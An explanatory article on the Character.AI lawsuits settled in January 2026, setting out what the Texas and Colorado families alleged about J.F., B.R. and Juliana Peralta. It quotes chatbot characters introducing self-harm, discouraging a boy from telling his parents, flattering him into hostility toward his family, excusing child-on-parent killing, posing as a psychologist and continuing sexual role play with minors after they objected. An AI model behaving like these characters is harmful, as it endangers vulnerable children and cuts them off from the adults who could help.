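# The Texas, Colorado and New York lawsuits settled with Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI and Google in January 2026

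## Which lawsuits were settled alongside Megan Garcia's, and who brought them?

Character.AI is an app on which people exchange written messages with chatbots that play a part, often a fictional character or a celebrity. In January 2026 the company behind it, Character Technologies, Inc., agreed in principle, along with its two founders and Google, to settle five lawsuits by parents who alleged that these chatbots had harmed their children. The best-known plaintiff was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose son had died by suicide. Five families in Texas, Colorado and New York had brought the other four cases.

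A conversation on the app looks much like texting a friend. The user picks a persona, which the company calls a character, and types a message. A large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words come next, replies in the character's voice, and the exchange can go on for as long as the user likes. Most characters are made by other users, who write a description, a greeting and sometimes sample dialogue, then publish the character for anyone to use. Users can rate replies from one to four stars, and the ratings affect how the character responds later. One Texas teenager talked with characters modelled on the singer Billie Eilish and on a crewmate from the video game *Among Us*, according to *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), filed by two parents, A.F. and A.R.

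Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, where De Freitas led the design of an experimental chatbot called Meena, later known as LaMDA. They opened a test version of Character.AI to the public in September 2022 and released phone apps in May 2023. Chatting was free, with an optional subscription at $9.99 a month. By January 2024 the site had 3.5 million visitors a day, the vast majority of them between 16 and 30. Younger children could also get the app, which A.F. and A.R. alleged was rated 12+ in Apple's App Store until July 2024. Google rehired both founders in 2024 and licensed the company's technology. Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters in November 2025. It sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational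 woes*.

### Garcia's case

Garcia sued on 22 October 2024 in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida (No. 6:24-cv-01903). Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February, aged 14. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) named the same defendants as the later suits: Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. According to the Associated Press (2026), she alleged that a character patterned on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* had drawn Sewell into what she called an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. Screenshots show that in its last messages the character professed love and urged him to "come home". She also alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when Sewell began writing about harming himself. Garcia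 (2025) later told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots of this kind are designed to hook children through humanlike mannerisms, constant validation and remembering what they confide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that a ruling at that stage decides whether the plaintiff has adequately pleaded a claim, not whether the alleged facts are true.

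### The four other lawsuits

All five cases began with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs (the people suing) set out what they believe happened, which laws they think the defendants broke and what they want the court to order. A complaint can include evidence, and the 126-page Texas complaint reproduces screenshots of one boy's chats. But it gives only one side's account, written before the defendants have answered it. None of the five cases reached a trial, so the last column of the table lists allegations, not court findings.

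| Lawsuit | Parents | Child and age | Home | Court and docket number | Filed | Main alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Texas case | A.F. | J.F., 17 | Upshur County, Texas | Eastern District of Texas, 2:24-cv-01014 | 9 December 2024 | Encouragement of self-harm and of violence against his parents; sexual exploitation |
| The Texas case | A.R. | B.R., 11 | Gregg County, Texas | The same | The same | Exposure to sexualised content |
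| The Peralta case | Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta | Juliana Peralta, 13 | Thornton, Colorado | District of Colorado, 1:25-cv-02907 | 15 September 2025 | Death by suicide after manipulative and sexual conversations |
| The T.S. case | E.S. and K.S. | "T.S.", 13 | Larimer County, Colorado | District of Colorado, 1:25-cv-02906 | 15 September 2025 | Sexual conversations that left her isolated and confused |
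| The Nina case | P.J. | "Nina", 15 | Saratoga County, New York | Northern District of New York, Albany Division; no number in the law firm's release | 16 September 2025 | Sexual role play and emotional manipulation; a suicide attempt, which she survived |

Juliana's age is from when she died, in November 2023. The other ages are those the lawyers gave when they sued. For the three 2025 cases, the ages, homes and alleged harms come from a press release by the Social Media Victims Law Center, the law firm that brought them. The release is a good source for what the families alleged, but it is partisan about what happened. Its ages differ from those in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), which lists the three girls as between 12 and 14. Bloomberg may have used Nina's age from when she was using the app.

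The settlement therefore covered five suits, with two in Colorado and one each in Florida, Texas and New York. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, also counted five from the court papers: Garcia's case and "four other cases". Those four involved five families and five children, because A.F. and A.R. sued together over a son and a daughter from different households. An agreement in principle sets the main terms, which the parties must then write up and sign. A judge usually has to approve the settlement when a child is a party, and the two Colorado cases were still awaiting approval when MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) appeared at the end of July.

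Only one of the four lawsuits, the Peralta case, is about a death. News reports have sometimes implied otherwise. The summary of CBS News' *At least 6 families sue Character.AI* said all the families were suing over the chatbot's alleged role in encouraging their children to take their own lives. That description fits Garcia and Juliana's parents, and arguably Nina's mother, whose daughter survived an attempt. But the parents of B.R. and T.S. complained mainly of sexual content, and the central claim in J.F.'s case was that characters had turned the boy against himself and his family. The difference also matters legally, because a wrongful-death claim lets relatives recover for the loss of someone who has died. In the other three lawsuits, the children were alive and were themselves the injured parties.

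### Errors and conflicts in the record

Sources on these cases contain several errors. For example, the law centre's release swaps the surnames of Juliana's parents, naming them as "Cynthia Peralta and William Montoya". CBS News interviewed her mother as Cynthia Montoya, and NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025) names her father as William Peralta. The court's title for the case, *Montoya et al.*, is consistent with these names.

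The lawyers mistakenly typed the docket number of Garcia's Florida case on the first page of the Texas complaint. The court's stamp at the bottom of each page has the correct number, 2:24-cv-01014, and the date, Monday, 9 December 2024. The date matches Michigan Public's (2024) report that the complaint reached the court just after midnight that day.

Accounts differ on when the three 2025 suits were filed. *Google And AI Co. Sued Over Teen Death, Sexual Content* (Dupont, 2025) dates them all to Monday, 15 September, while *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) spreads them over Monday and Tuesday, the 16th. The dockets support the Bloomberg Law dates. The entry for the Peralta case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (Law360, 2025), is dated Monday, and the entry for the Nina case, *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et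 al* (Law360, 2025), is dated Tuesday. The T.S. case was almost certainly filed on Monday too, since its number comes immediately before the Peralta number in the same court.

It is unclear whether there was a sixth suit. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots' Harm To Minors* (2025), wrote that the three new cases brought the known total against the company to six. The cases on record add up to five: Garcia's, the Texas case, which Law360's *Character AI Faces 2nd Suit Claiming AI Harmed Child* (2024) treated as the second, and the three new ones. Mealey's did not name the extra case.

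Mealey's may have reached six by counting families rather than lawsuits, as CBS News did when it counted Garcia's family and the five in the table. It may also have included a suit against a different company. Bloomberg Government reported six suits in October 2025, but its total included one that the family of a teenager named Raine had brought in California against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Or Mealey's may have known of a case that other reports missed. No report of the January settlements mentions a sixth suit, and on present evidence it was probably never a separate case against Character.AI.

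The Virginia case was not one of the six. According to Mealey's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025), a family sued the company in federal court in Norfolk over sexual conversations with an 11-year-old. That report is dated 24 December 2025, three months after the count of six, and Virginia is not among the four states where the Associated Press found settlements. The Virginia family might still have benefited later. In a joint motion of 6 January 2026, described in Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026), the two sides told the Texas court that their deal would probably resolve similar cases globally. This was only their expectation, however, and a family outside the agreement would have had to accept terms of its own.

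### The lawyers, and the initials

Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all five settled suits, Duffy reported. He founded the law firm in 2021 to bring product liability claims against technology companies, like those a buyer might bring against the maker of a faulty car. The center worked with the Tech Justice Law Project on the Texas case and with the law firm McKool Smith on the three 2025 suits. The center and the Tech Justice Law Project have since filed seven suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

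The shared lawyers help explain why the complaints resemble one another, and perhaps why the cases settled together. When two complaints describe the app's design in similar terms, the similarity may come from the drafting, so the descriptions are not two independent observations. The chat logs and the children's histories are separate evidence for each family.

Most of these families appear under initials. Federal court rules require public filings to identify minors by their initials, and even Garcia's complaint called her son "S.R.S III" in its title. A parent's full name would identify the child, so A.F., A.R., E.S., K.S. and P.J. used initials too. Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies* cites the families' privacy and safety as the reason in the Texas case. "Nina" is a pseudonym used in the court papers. Juliana's parents, like Garcia, sued under their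 own names and have spoken publicly about their daughter.

A.F. gave up some of her anonymity on 16 September 2025, the day P.J.'s suit began in New York, by testifying before a Senate subcommittee. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F.*, said she had stayed anonymous to protect her family's privacy and was now coming forward to speak for her son and for other people's children. Garcia testified at the same hearing, and A.F. told the senators that Garcia's example had given her the courage to sue.

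## What did the two Texas families say happened to J.F. and B.R.?

A.F. sued over messages she had found on her son J.F.'s phone thirteen months earlier. Her account of him fills more than sixty numbered paragraphs of the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* and includes screenshots of his chats. A.R.'s account of her daughter, B.R., is eight paragraphs long and quotes no chats.

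### J.F. before and after the download

J.F. lived with his parents and siblings in Upshur County, in East Texas. A.F. described him as a kind, sweet boy with high-functioning autism who gave hugs, helped around the house and adored his little brother. He went to church with his family on Sundays and to church youth activities on Wednesdays.

J.F. had some difficulties before he used the app. Shortly before the pandemic he began to struggle at school, which A.F. said was not following his special-education plan. His parents switched to homeschooling, and by her account he thrived until about the summer of 2023. The Washington Post's *An AI companion suggested he kill his parents* (2024), for which A.F. gave an interview, reported that he also had social and emotional problems that made it harder to make friends. She thought this was why he trusted the characters: "he almost did want them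 to be his friends in real life."

His parents allowed no social media at home and limited him to two hours of free screen time a day. They had also set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+. Character.AI was then rated 12+, so J.F. could install it without asking. A.F. alleged that he did so in about April 2023, when he was 15, and that neither parent knew. The phone apps did not come out until May 2023, so he either installed the app a little later or started on the website. He was 15 or 16 during the conversations his mother found. News reports usually describe him as 17, his age when she sued.

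A.F. alleged that within months J.F. had almost stopped talking and was hiding in his room. He ate less and lost twenty pounds. He had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house and suffered from severe anxiety and depression for the first time in his life. A.F. added in her Senate testimony that he had stopped bathing.

That autumn J.F. asked to go back to public school, but his parents thought he had become too erratic and aggressive to be safe around other students. He flew into rages over household rules that had caused no trouble before. When his parents cut his screen time further, he screamed that they were destroying his life and threatened to report them for child abuse. He tried to run away a few times. A.F. was sometimes afraid to be alone with him, and she began researching inpatient facilities across Texas. The family took him to a psychologist and other therapists, none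 of whom could explain the change.

A.F. suspected that the answer was on J.F.'s phone. When she took it in September 2023, he pushed her. She searched his texts, emails and notes and found nothing. When she tried again in late October, he punched and kicked her, bit her hand, and had to be physically restrained. The complaint includes a photograph of her injury. A.F. said he had never been violent before he used Character.AI.

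Around 4 November she took the phone while he was asleep. She found a text urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI, with a screenshot of a chat that was negative about their parents. She opened the app and read his conversations. She told the Post that at first she thought a real person had been writing to her son, and that learning it was a chatbot made it worse. She also found photographs of J.F.'s self-inflicted injuries. When she asked about them, he told her the app had taught him how to self-harm.

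### What the characters wrote to J.F.

The complaint includes only some of the messages that A.F. and her husband captured, and they captured only part of what they found on the phone. Character.AI holds the rest. There may be more on J.F.'s iPad, which his parents locked in a safe. He had changed the passcode, refused to unlock the iPad and said he would destroy it if they gave it back.

The app lets users rewrite a character's reply. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, it labels any reply that a user has changed, and the families' lawyers said that nobody had altered the chats in their screenshots. If that is true, the wording is probably reliable. But readers still see only the exchanges that the parents saved and the lawyers chose, often without the messages before and after.

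**Self-harm.** A.F. alleged that J.F. had never harmed himself before using the app and that a character named Shonie brought up self-harm unprompted. Shonie told him that it had hurt itself when it was sad and that this had briefly relieved it. It said it was telling him because it loved him, and that it feared he would not love it back if he knew. The lawyers compared this to grooming, in which an abuser shares secrets to build trust and make harmful behaviour seem normal.

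In Tech Justice Law Project's press release, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI's Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024), the lawyers went further and said multiple chatbots had "instructed and encouraged" J.F. to self-harm. The words they quoted from Shonie describe the character's own supposed experience and contain no instruction. The claim that the app taught him how to self-harm is based on what J.F. told his mother.

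The sources also differ on which character it was. When Senator Josh Hawley displayed the chat at the September 2025 hearing, A.F. said it came from the Billie Eilish character, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The complaint and the Post's caption to the screenshot both name Shonie, so A.F. probably misremembered.

After J.F. began harming himself, another character told him that his parents were the cause. "They are ruining your life," it wrote, and asked how they could live with themselves. He told characters that it was a miracle he had any will to live and that his family was lucky he was alive. A.F. alleged that the app did not flag these remarks, warn him or direct him to help.

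J.F. told one character that he planned to show his injuries to his parents so they could help him. "Bro, that ain't the move," it replied, in the version that Hawley read to the subcommittee. It added that his mother and father seemed unlikely to care, and J.F. agreed. This is some of the most damaging material in the complaint because J.F. had already decided to seek help and the character discouraged him.

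Not every character responded like this. One asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to "call a hotline or something" first. Another, Bully Xiao, harshly criticised him for thinking that self-harm would get him attention, but did not encourage it. According to the complaint, these were among the few exchanges A.F. found in which a character recognised how serious his self-harm was. Her lawyers argued that the replies supported their case because a safe product would have sent any user who mentioned self-harm to professional help by default, whichever character the user had picked.

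J.F.'s family said the characters turned him against his parents. In many of the quoted messages, characters were responding to ordinary teenage complaints. When J.F. wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree", a character replied that they were "way too protective and won't let you grow up". Another called it "awful" that they took his phone away at night. Bully Xiao, the character that had criticised his self-harm, insulted his mother with an obscenity.

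A.F. had encouraged J.F. to take up drawing and offered to buy him an electric pencil sharpener, but she forgot it on her next trip to the store. When he complained to a character based on Astolfo, it replied that his parents seemed to be trying to "kill your hobbies so you have no joy in life" and that this would fit a pattern of neglect. When J.F. mentioned on another occasion that his mother had been upset by a song with a violent lyric and told him to turn it off, the *Among Us* crewmate called his parents "weird and controlling".

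A.F.'s lawyers attributed such replies to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with and flatter users. They alleged that the company had designed the app to keep people chatting and that agreeing with them helps do that. Several of these replies go beyond agreement. When J.F. made a qualified complaint about his parents, the character dropped the qualification and made the complaint worse.

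The same characters praised him and declared their love. Shonie wrote that it could never express "how much you mean to me and how much I adore you". Another message called his stutter, face and laugh perfect. The Billie Eilish character called him "very very cute". A.F. says that these messages made him trust what the characters wrote about his family, and that he came to believe only the characters loved him.

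J.F. also talked with at least one character that presented itself as a psychologist. It told him that his parents had almost stolen his childhood and deprived him of memories that most people have of growing up. The complaint quotes only this exchange, so it is unclear how often he talked with the character or whether he believed it was a real psychologist.

**Religion.** A.F. found chats in which characters cited Bible passages to argue that Christians were sexist and hypocritical. In one chat that Hawley displayed, the character said Christians pretended certain verses did not exist. J.F. stopped going to church and said he no longer believed in God. A.F. considered this a serious harm, both in itself and because the congregation had been J.F.'s main source of support outside the family.

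The complaint describes one sexual exchange involving J.F. A character playing members of a family made an advance, he objected, and the character continued. His parents said they had no access to the rest of his conversations with characters of this kind. A.F. later testified that the app had exposed J.F. to sexual exploitation for months. There is much less quoted evidence for this than there is about his parents and self-harm.

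**Violence.** Several characters encouraged J.F. to defy his parents. The Billie Eilish character called him a spoiled kid for putting up with them and kept telling him to "just do something about it". Another told him his parents did not deserve to have children.

The most widely reported message came after J.F. complained about his screen time limits. The character wrote that it was sometimes not surprised to read in the news that a child had killed his parents after years of abuse. "I just have no hope for your parents," it added, with a frowning emoji. The Star's *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures* (2024) reads as if the teenager who received this message and the autistic boy in the lawsuit were different people, but both were J.F.

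In the heading above this message, the complaint accuses the app of encouraging J.F. to murder his parents. That overstates the message, which does not tell him to kill anyone. A.F. described it more accurately to the Senate when she said the app told her son that killing his parents "would be an understandable response". Even on that reading, the character was comparing a daily screen limit to years of abuse, in a conversation with a boy who was already in conflict with his parents.

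### J.F. after November 2023

A.F. told the Post that the dates of the chats matched changes in her son's behaviour. For example, she said his relationship with his younger brother worsened after a character told him that his parents loved his siblings more. At the hearing she said he began to harm himself around the time a character first brought up self-harm. The timing fits her belief that the app caused his decline but does not prove it. It comes from her own reading of the messages, and the complaint gives no dates for individual chats.

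A.F. said that mental health professionals dismissed the chats when she described them. One psychologist responded that a chatbot "isn't real". When A.F. asked whether the messages would matter more if a person had sent them, the answer was always an immediate yes. She and her husband felt like failures and feared that relatives would not believe them. She felt comfortable talking only to her brother, who works in technology. When he saw the news of Garcia's lawsuit in October 2024, he told her that J.F.'s chats had seemed even worse. She then contacted the lawyers.

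J.F.'s parents replaced his phone with one that allows calls and texts but no apps. He told them he would use Character.AI again at the first opportunity, which they took as a sign of addiction. His condition did not improve. In December 2024, while the lawyers were preparing the complaint, he tried to harm himself in front of his younger siblings. A.F. took him to an emergency room and then to an inpatient facility. He did not yet know that his mother was suing.

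By September 2025 he had spent six months in residential treatment, with constant monitoring to keep him alive. A.F. told the subcommittee that his parents had originally placed him there partly because he was suicidal. During the arbitration that stalled the case, Character.AI required him to answer lawyers' questions under oath in a deposition. A.F. testified that this went against the advice of his mental health team. She later wrote to Senator Cory Booker, in answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), that the deposition was traumatic and that the company had asked questions for no more than ten minutes of it.

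### B.R.

B.R. lived in Gregg County, next to Upshur. Her mother, A.R., works with middle-school students and often brought B.R. to the after-school youth groups she organised. At one of these, a sixth-grader showed Character.AI to B.R., who was nine and in third grade, and B.R. downloaded it to her own device. A.R. presumed that her daughter had registered with an older age, but also alleged that both Texas children had made it clear to the characters that they were minors. Both could be true, since a child can enter one age when signing up and mention another in conversation.

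A.R. discovered the app in October 2024, when B.R. was about 11. She believed her daughter had been using it for almost two years. That may be a slight overestimate, because the phone apps had been available for only 17 months. B.R. could have started on the website, though the complaint mentions only a download.

A.R. alleged that throughout this time the app exposed B.R. to "hypersexualized interactions" unsuitable for her age, and that B.R. developed sexualised behaviour prematurely as a result. She also alleged that her daughter had become dependent on the app and looked for it at every opportunity, even though A.R. restricted her access to devices as far as she could. According to A.R., the company also collected personal information about her daughter without telling her or asking for her consent.

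The account does not name any character B.R. talked to, quote any messages or date any conversations. It also does not describe the behaviour that worried her mother, or mention a diagnosis or treatment. Some of it is pleaded "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

The lack of detail has plausible explanations. A.R. had known about the app for only about two months when she sued, whereas A.F. had had her son's phone for more than a year. According to the complaint, chat histories are difficult to download and the app does not always keep them after an update. A.R. may also have wanted to keep details about a young child out of a public document. But readers cannot judge from the complaint how explicit the conversations were, how often they took place or who began them.

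Two long sexual transcripts attached to the complaint come from a test in August 2024, not from B.R.'s chats. An adult posing as a child who had turned 13 that day opened an account, spent just under an hour with characters that the app recommended, and recorded the screen. In one conversation the tester typed 80 words and the character produced 4,135, including a sexual scene.

The transcript is useful evidence that the app would engage in sexual role play with an account that gave its user's age as 13. But the tester sent few messages, and some of them played along with the scene, so it is weaker evidence of what would have happened to a child who didn't play along. It also doesn't show what B.R. saw on her own account.

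### How Character.AI and Google replied

Character.AI declined to comment on the lawsuit, but its spokesperson, Chelsea Harrison, told the Post that the company's goal was a space "both engaging and safe". She said it had improved how it detected and responded to conversations about suicide, and was developing a model for teenagers. A spokesperson told NPR that the company's safeguards already included such a model, which made teenagers less likely to encounter "sensitive or suggestive content". Shazeer and De Freitas did not reply to NPR's requests for comment.

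Google spokesperson José Castañeda told the Post that Google and Character.AI were completely separate and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology. He also said that Google took a "cautious and responsible approach" to its own AI products. Google also told Futurism, a technology news site, that the companies were unrelated. The families disputed this.

The Star reported that Character.AI announced safety measures on 12 December, three days after the families sued. Users under 18 would have a separate model with stricter filters and more conservative responses. The app would flag content about suicide and direct users to a national helpline. Characters presented as therapists or doctors would carry a note that they were no substitute for professional advice. The company also promised reminders to take breaks, clearer notices that the characters were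 not real people, and parental controls in early 2025.

Several of these measures address problems that A.F. described, such as the lack of a helpline message and the character that posed as a psychologist. But they came more than a year after she found J.F.'s chats. She alleged that the app did not distinguish between children and adults when he was using it. In their complaint, the families had also criticised an earlier round of changes, which the company launched on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued. They argued that the company's quick response showed it could easily have added basic protections before releasing the app.

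None of these statements confirmed or denied that the characters had sent J.F. the messages in the screenshots. After A.F. and the other parents testified in September 2025, Character.AI spokesperson Kathryn Kelly told NPR (2025) that the company sent them its "deepest sympathies". A.F. was still not satisfied with the company's safeguards. She wrote in her answers to Booker that the filter might hide a harmful reply behind a warning, but a child could keep pressing return until the app produced a harmful reply that got past the filter.

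## What did Juliana Peralta's parents say happened to her?

Juliana's parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, did not read her chats until 2025, more than a year after she died. In their complaint, they pieced together her last three months from the chats, her handwritten journals and a police report. Their two main allegations about the conversations are that Juliana repeatedly told a character called Hero that she wanted to die and nobody was alerted, and that different characters drew her into sexual conversations.

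Journalists have seen some of this evidence. The Washington Post viewed 300 pages of Juliana's conversations for *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), and 60 Minutes read more than 300 pages of her chats with Hero for CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*. The pages presumably came from the family or their lawyers, but they included long stretches of conversation, whereas most of what is known about J.F.'s chats comes from screenshots that his parents took and the lawyers selected.

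### Juliana's last months

Juliana was an eighth-grader in Thornton, a Denver suburb. She belonged to the National Junior Honor Society, drew, played music and loved anime. Montoya told the Post that she got used to teachers calling to praise her daughter, once for rescuing a friend from bullies and once for helping a substitute teacher in distress. In some ways Juliana was still a young child. She slept in a pink Disney princess bedroom until less than a year before her death, according to CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*. When Montoya began to peel off one of the stickers, Juliana panicked and stuck it back on.

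Her parents told 60 Minutes that she had mild anxiety but had been doing well. In August 2023 she downloaded Character.AI without their knowledge. The app's 12+ rating meant that she, like J.F., did not need their approval. Family rules required everyone to charge their devices in the hallway at night, and Montoya occasionally checked the apps on Juliana's phone. She noticed that her daughter was using her phone more than usual but thought she was texting friends. "I didn't know I needed to look for it," she said of the app.

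That autumn Juliana became quiet and moody, which Montoya put down to growing up. "Silence and distance were the norm" at the dinner table, according to the complaint. Her grades also fell, Montoya later told state lawmakers, according to Colorado Newsline's *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn't do enough to protect kids*. Her parents alleged that within a few weeks she had become "harmfully dependent" on the app and was pulling away from people.

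They also alleged that characters sent her messages whenever she stopped replying, and that this made it hard for her to sleep, according to IBTimes UK's *'You're Mine to Do Whatever I Want'*. That is hard to reconcile with her phone charging in the hallway, unless she sometimes broke the rule or the messages upset her earlier in the evening. The claim that the app sent messages to draw her back is easier to believe, because her parents said it was still sending notifications to her phone more than two years after she died, as Futurism's *Years After a Girl's Death, the AIs That Killed Her* reported.

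Montoya recognised that Juliana was struggling and made her an appointment with a therapist. Juliana died on 8 November 2023, about a week before the appointment. Her mother found her the next morning, when it was time for school.

Anthony May, founder of the company Need An Attorney, told NTD that parents have a duty to supervise apps. He thought closer supervision would have been appropriate once Juliana clearly needed help from outside the home. But Montoya did not know that her daughter was suicidal, and what she saw looked like ordinary texting.

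### What Hero wrote to her

Hero was based on a character in the video game *Omori*. Juliana, who called herself Kin on the app, at first wrote to it about difficult classes and trouble with friends. When she said her friends were leaving her out, it answered, "I'll never leave you out Kin!" It told her she was a good friend and did not deserve to be ignored.

Her early chats were mostly about school and friends, but her messages grew darker. 60 Minutes found that she told Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal. Her parents alleged that she mentioned thoughts of self-harm almost daily. She used the app for less than three months, and given the ordinary early chats, many of the 55 statements probably came close together, which is compatible with her parents' description.

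Montoya said that when Juliana wrote that she could not keep going or was crying herself to sleep, Hero would give her a "pep talk". It would tell her not to talk like that, that it cared about her and that it would always be there.

The best-known example dates from October 2023, according to Gold's *More families sue Character.AI developer*. Juliana wrote that there was no hope and that she was going to write her suicide letter in red ink. Hero replied, "Hey Kin, stop right there. Please," with a sad face. It told her she could not "think of solutions like that" and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I."

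Juliana's message ended with "im so done" and two skull emojis. She had told Hero similar things many times, and her last handwritten note, dated that same month, was in red ink. Without that context, the message could pass for teenage exaggeration.

Hero's reply objected at once, sounded concerned and did not encourage her to die. Its weakness is that the last sentence offered Hero as her partner in getting through the crisis, when Hero could only send another message. A classmate who received the same message from Juliana could have told a teacher or called her mother. "She didn't need a pep talk, she needed immediate hospitalization," Montoya told the Post.

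The central allegation in her parents' complaint is that the defendants did not then point Juliana to resources, tell her parents, report her plan to the authorities or even stop the conversation.

Character.AI's account supports part of this. Its spokesperson Cassie Lawrence confirmed to the Post that the company first added a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline around October 2024. That was about two years after the app launched and eleven months after Juliana died, so she could not have seen it. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had shown such messages for years to people who searched for or tried to post terms related to suicide.

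Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist and chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that the right support at a critical moment can help a suicidal person survive. She said a chatbot should ideally steer the person towards a crisis line, a mental health professional or a trusted adult. She thought the software in some publicised cases had instead stressed empathy and the specialness of the relationship "over the person staying alive".

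Hero did some of what Moutier recommended. It suggested that Juliana tell people in her life how she felt and advised her to go to the therapy appointment. This was good advice, but her messages were urgent, and she needed help that day, before the appointment.

The same advice also complicates her parents' allegation that the app isolated her. They wrote in the complaint that the defendants had "severed" her healthy attachments to family and friends by design. Hero doesn't attack her parents in any of the published messages, though several characters had attacked J.F.'s parents. But Juliana's parents said that Hero repeatedly encouraged her to return to the app, "both implicitly and explicitly", and that its messages were designed to persuade her it was better than human friends. They believed she no longer felt able to confide in anyone else. Montoya told CBS News she would like to think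 that, without the app, Juliana would have kept coming to her for help.

A girl who can describe her worst feelings every night to a chatbot that always answers kindly may feel less need to tell her mother. This is a more plausible account than one in which Hero drove Juliana away from her family. But the chats alone don't establish whether she stopped confiding in people because of Hero or turned to Hero because she already found it hard to confide in them. According to the Post, she felt isolated when she started the chats.

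The Social Media Victims Law Center stated that Juliana expressed suicidal thoughts "only to the chatbots", but the Post reported that she also made a handful of posts about her mental health on Discord and TikTok, one of which appeared to refer to suicide. Montoya found the posts only much later, and Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the firm, said they did not stand out.

### The sexual conversations

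Montoya told 60 Minutes that Juliana had sexually explicit conversations with 10 to 20 characters and initiated none of them. According to the complaint, these were her "first and only sexual experiences".

The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025) quotes an exchange in which a character sent Juliana a graphic message and she replied "quit it". The sexual messages continued, as they had when J.F. objected, and some described acts without consent. Other messages were romantic. One character wrote in capital letters that it could not live without her, then asked her to tell it a secret and promised not to tell anyone. Another wrote that it could see the two of them "being more than just friends".

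Juliana's reply "quit it" is direct evidence that she resisted in at least one conversation. There is less evidence that she never started any of the sexual conversations. Her mother concluded this from reading the chats, but the 60 Minutes team described reading only the ones with Hero, and the published excerpts are too short to show how most of the sexual conversations began.

Bergman, the family's lawyer, told CBS News that an adult who did this online with a child would be in jail under Colorado's law against grooming. Her parents alleged in the complaint that the conversations would have led to a criminal investigation in any other circumstance.

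The two allegations describe different failures, though news reports often run them together. The complaint about Hero is mainly that a friendly character kept chatting when a child needed urgent help. A crisis pop-up or an alert to her parents might have addressed that, but neither would have stopped another character from sending her sexual messages. To prevent those, the company would have had to filter what its characters wrote or keep children off the app.

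### Why her parents sued almost two years later

When officers arrived, Character.AI was open on Juliana's phone. 60 Minutes reported that it was showing a "romantic" conversation, but did not say which character she had been talking to. Her parents received the police report six months later, but Montoya did not know the app and associated it with her daughter's interest in Disney characters and anime.

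In 2025, Montoya learned what Juliana had been using Character.AI for, after she found the social media posts and turned to the law center for help. Marquez-Garrett went through Juliana's notebooks with her and noticed that some of the writing resembled notes by Sewell Setzer, Garcia's son. A technical consultant then came to the house and helped Montoya retrieve the conversations from the phone. In them, Juliana had told Hero what she intended to do.

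Juliana's parents filed their wrongful-death suit on 15 September 2025, 22 months after she died. They took that long because they had not known there were chats to look for, and because Garcia's case, which gave the lawyers something to compare the chats with, did not begin until October 2024.

### "I will shift"

Marquez-Garrett noticed that Juliana and Sewell had each written "I will shift" over and over in their journals, dozens of times according to Tangermann's *Two Teens Allegedly Killed by AI Wrote the Same Eerie Phrase*.

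In their report on Juliana's death, the police had already linked the phrase to the idea that people can move their consciousness from their current reality to a "desired reality". Followers call this reality shifting and discuss it in online forums, where many describe trying to enter a fictional world.

The law center also said that Juliana, like Sewell, appeared to have believed she could exist in the reality Character.AI had created. On this reading, she may have thought that dying would take her to Hero. Her lawyers pointed to the matching journals and to conversations in which she and Hero discussed shifting. In one, Hero called it "incredible" to think how many realities there could be and said it liked to imagine other versions of themselves "living some awesome life in a completely different world".

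Sewell's case made the inference seem more likely. His family alleged that the Daenerys character he had talked with urged his aunt to "come to my reality" when she later tested it. Hero's published message is milder. It presents other worlds as pleasant to imagine, but does not connect them with death or invite Juliana to go to one.

The two teenagers could also have picked up the matching phrase from the same online practice, without either learning it from a chatbot. Tangermann found a Reddit comment from 2019 that gave "I will shift" as an example of an affirmation, a sentence that followers repeat in the hope of shifting. Character.AI was not founded until 2021. Repeating the phrase does not necessarily indicate a wish to die, since people in these forums describe having shifted and returned.

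In the complaint, Juliana's parents accepted that she might have learned of shifting elsewhere. They alleged only that Hero "reinforced and encouraged" the idea. The quoted message supports that narrower claim.

Tangermann found people in a shifting forum who used Character.AI to talk with characters from the worlds they hoped to reach, and several who described themselves or others as addicted to the app. Character.AI also had a character called "Reality shifting", with more than 63,000 recorded interactions, that helped users write scripts for their desired realities. Some followers of reality shifting have warned that people can read suicidal themes into it. Juliana, who was 13 and depressed, might have done so with or without Hero.

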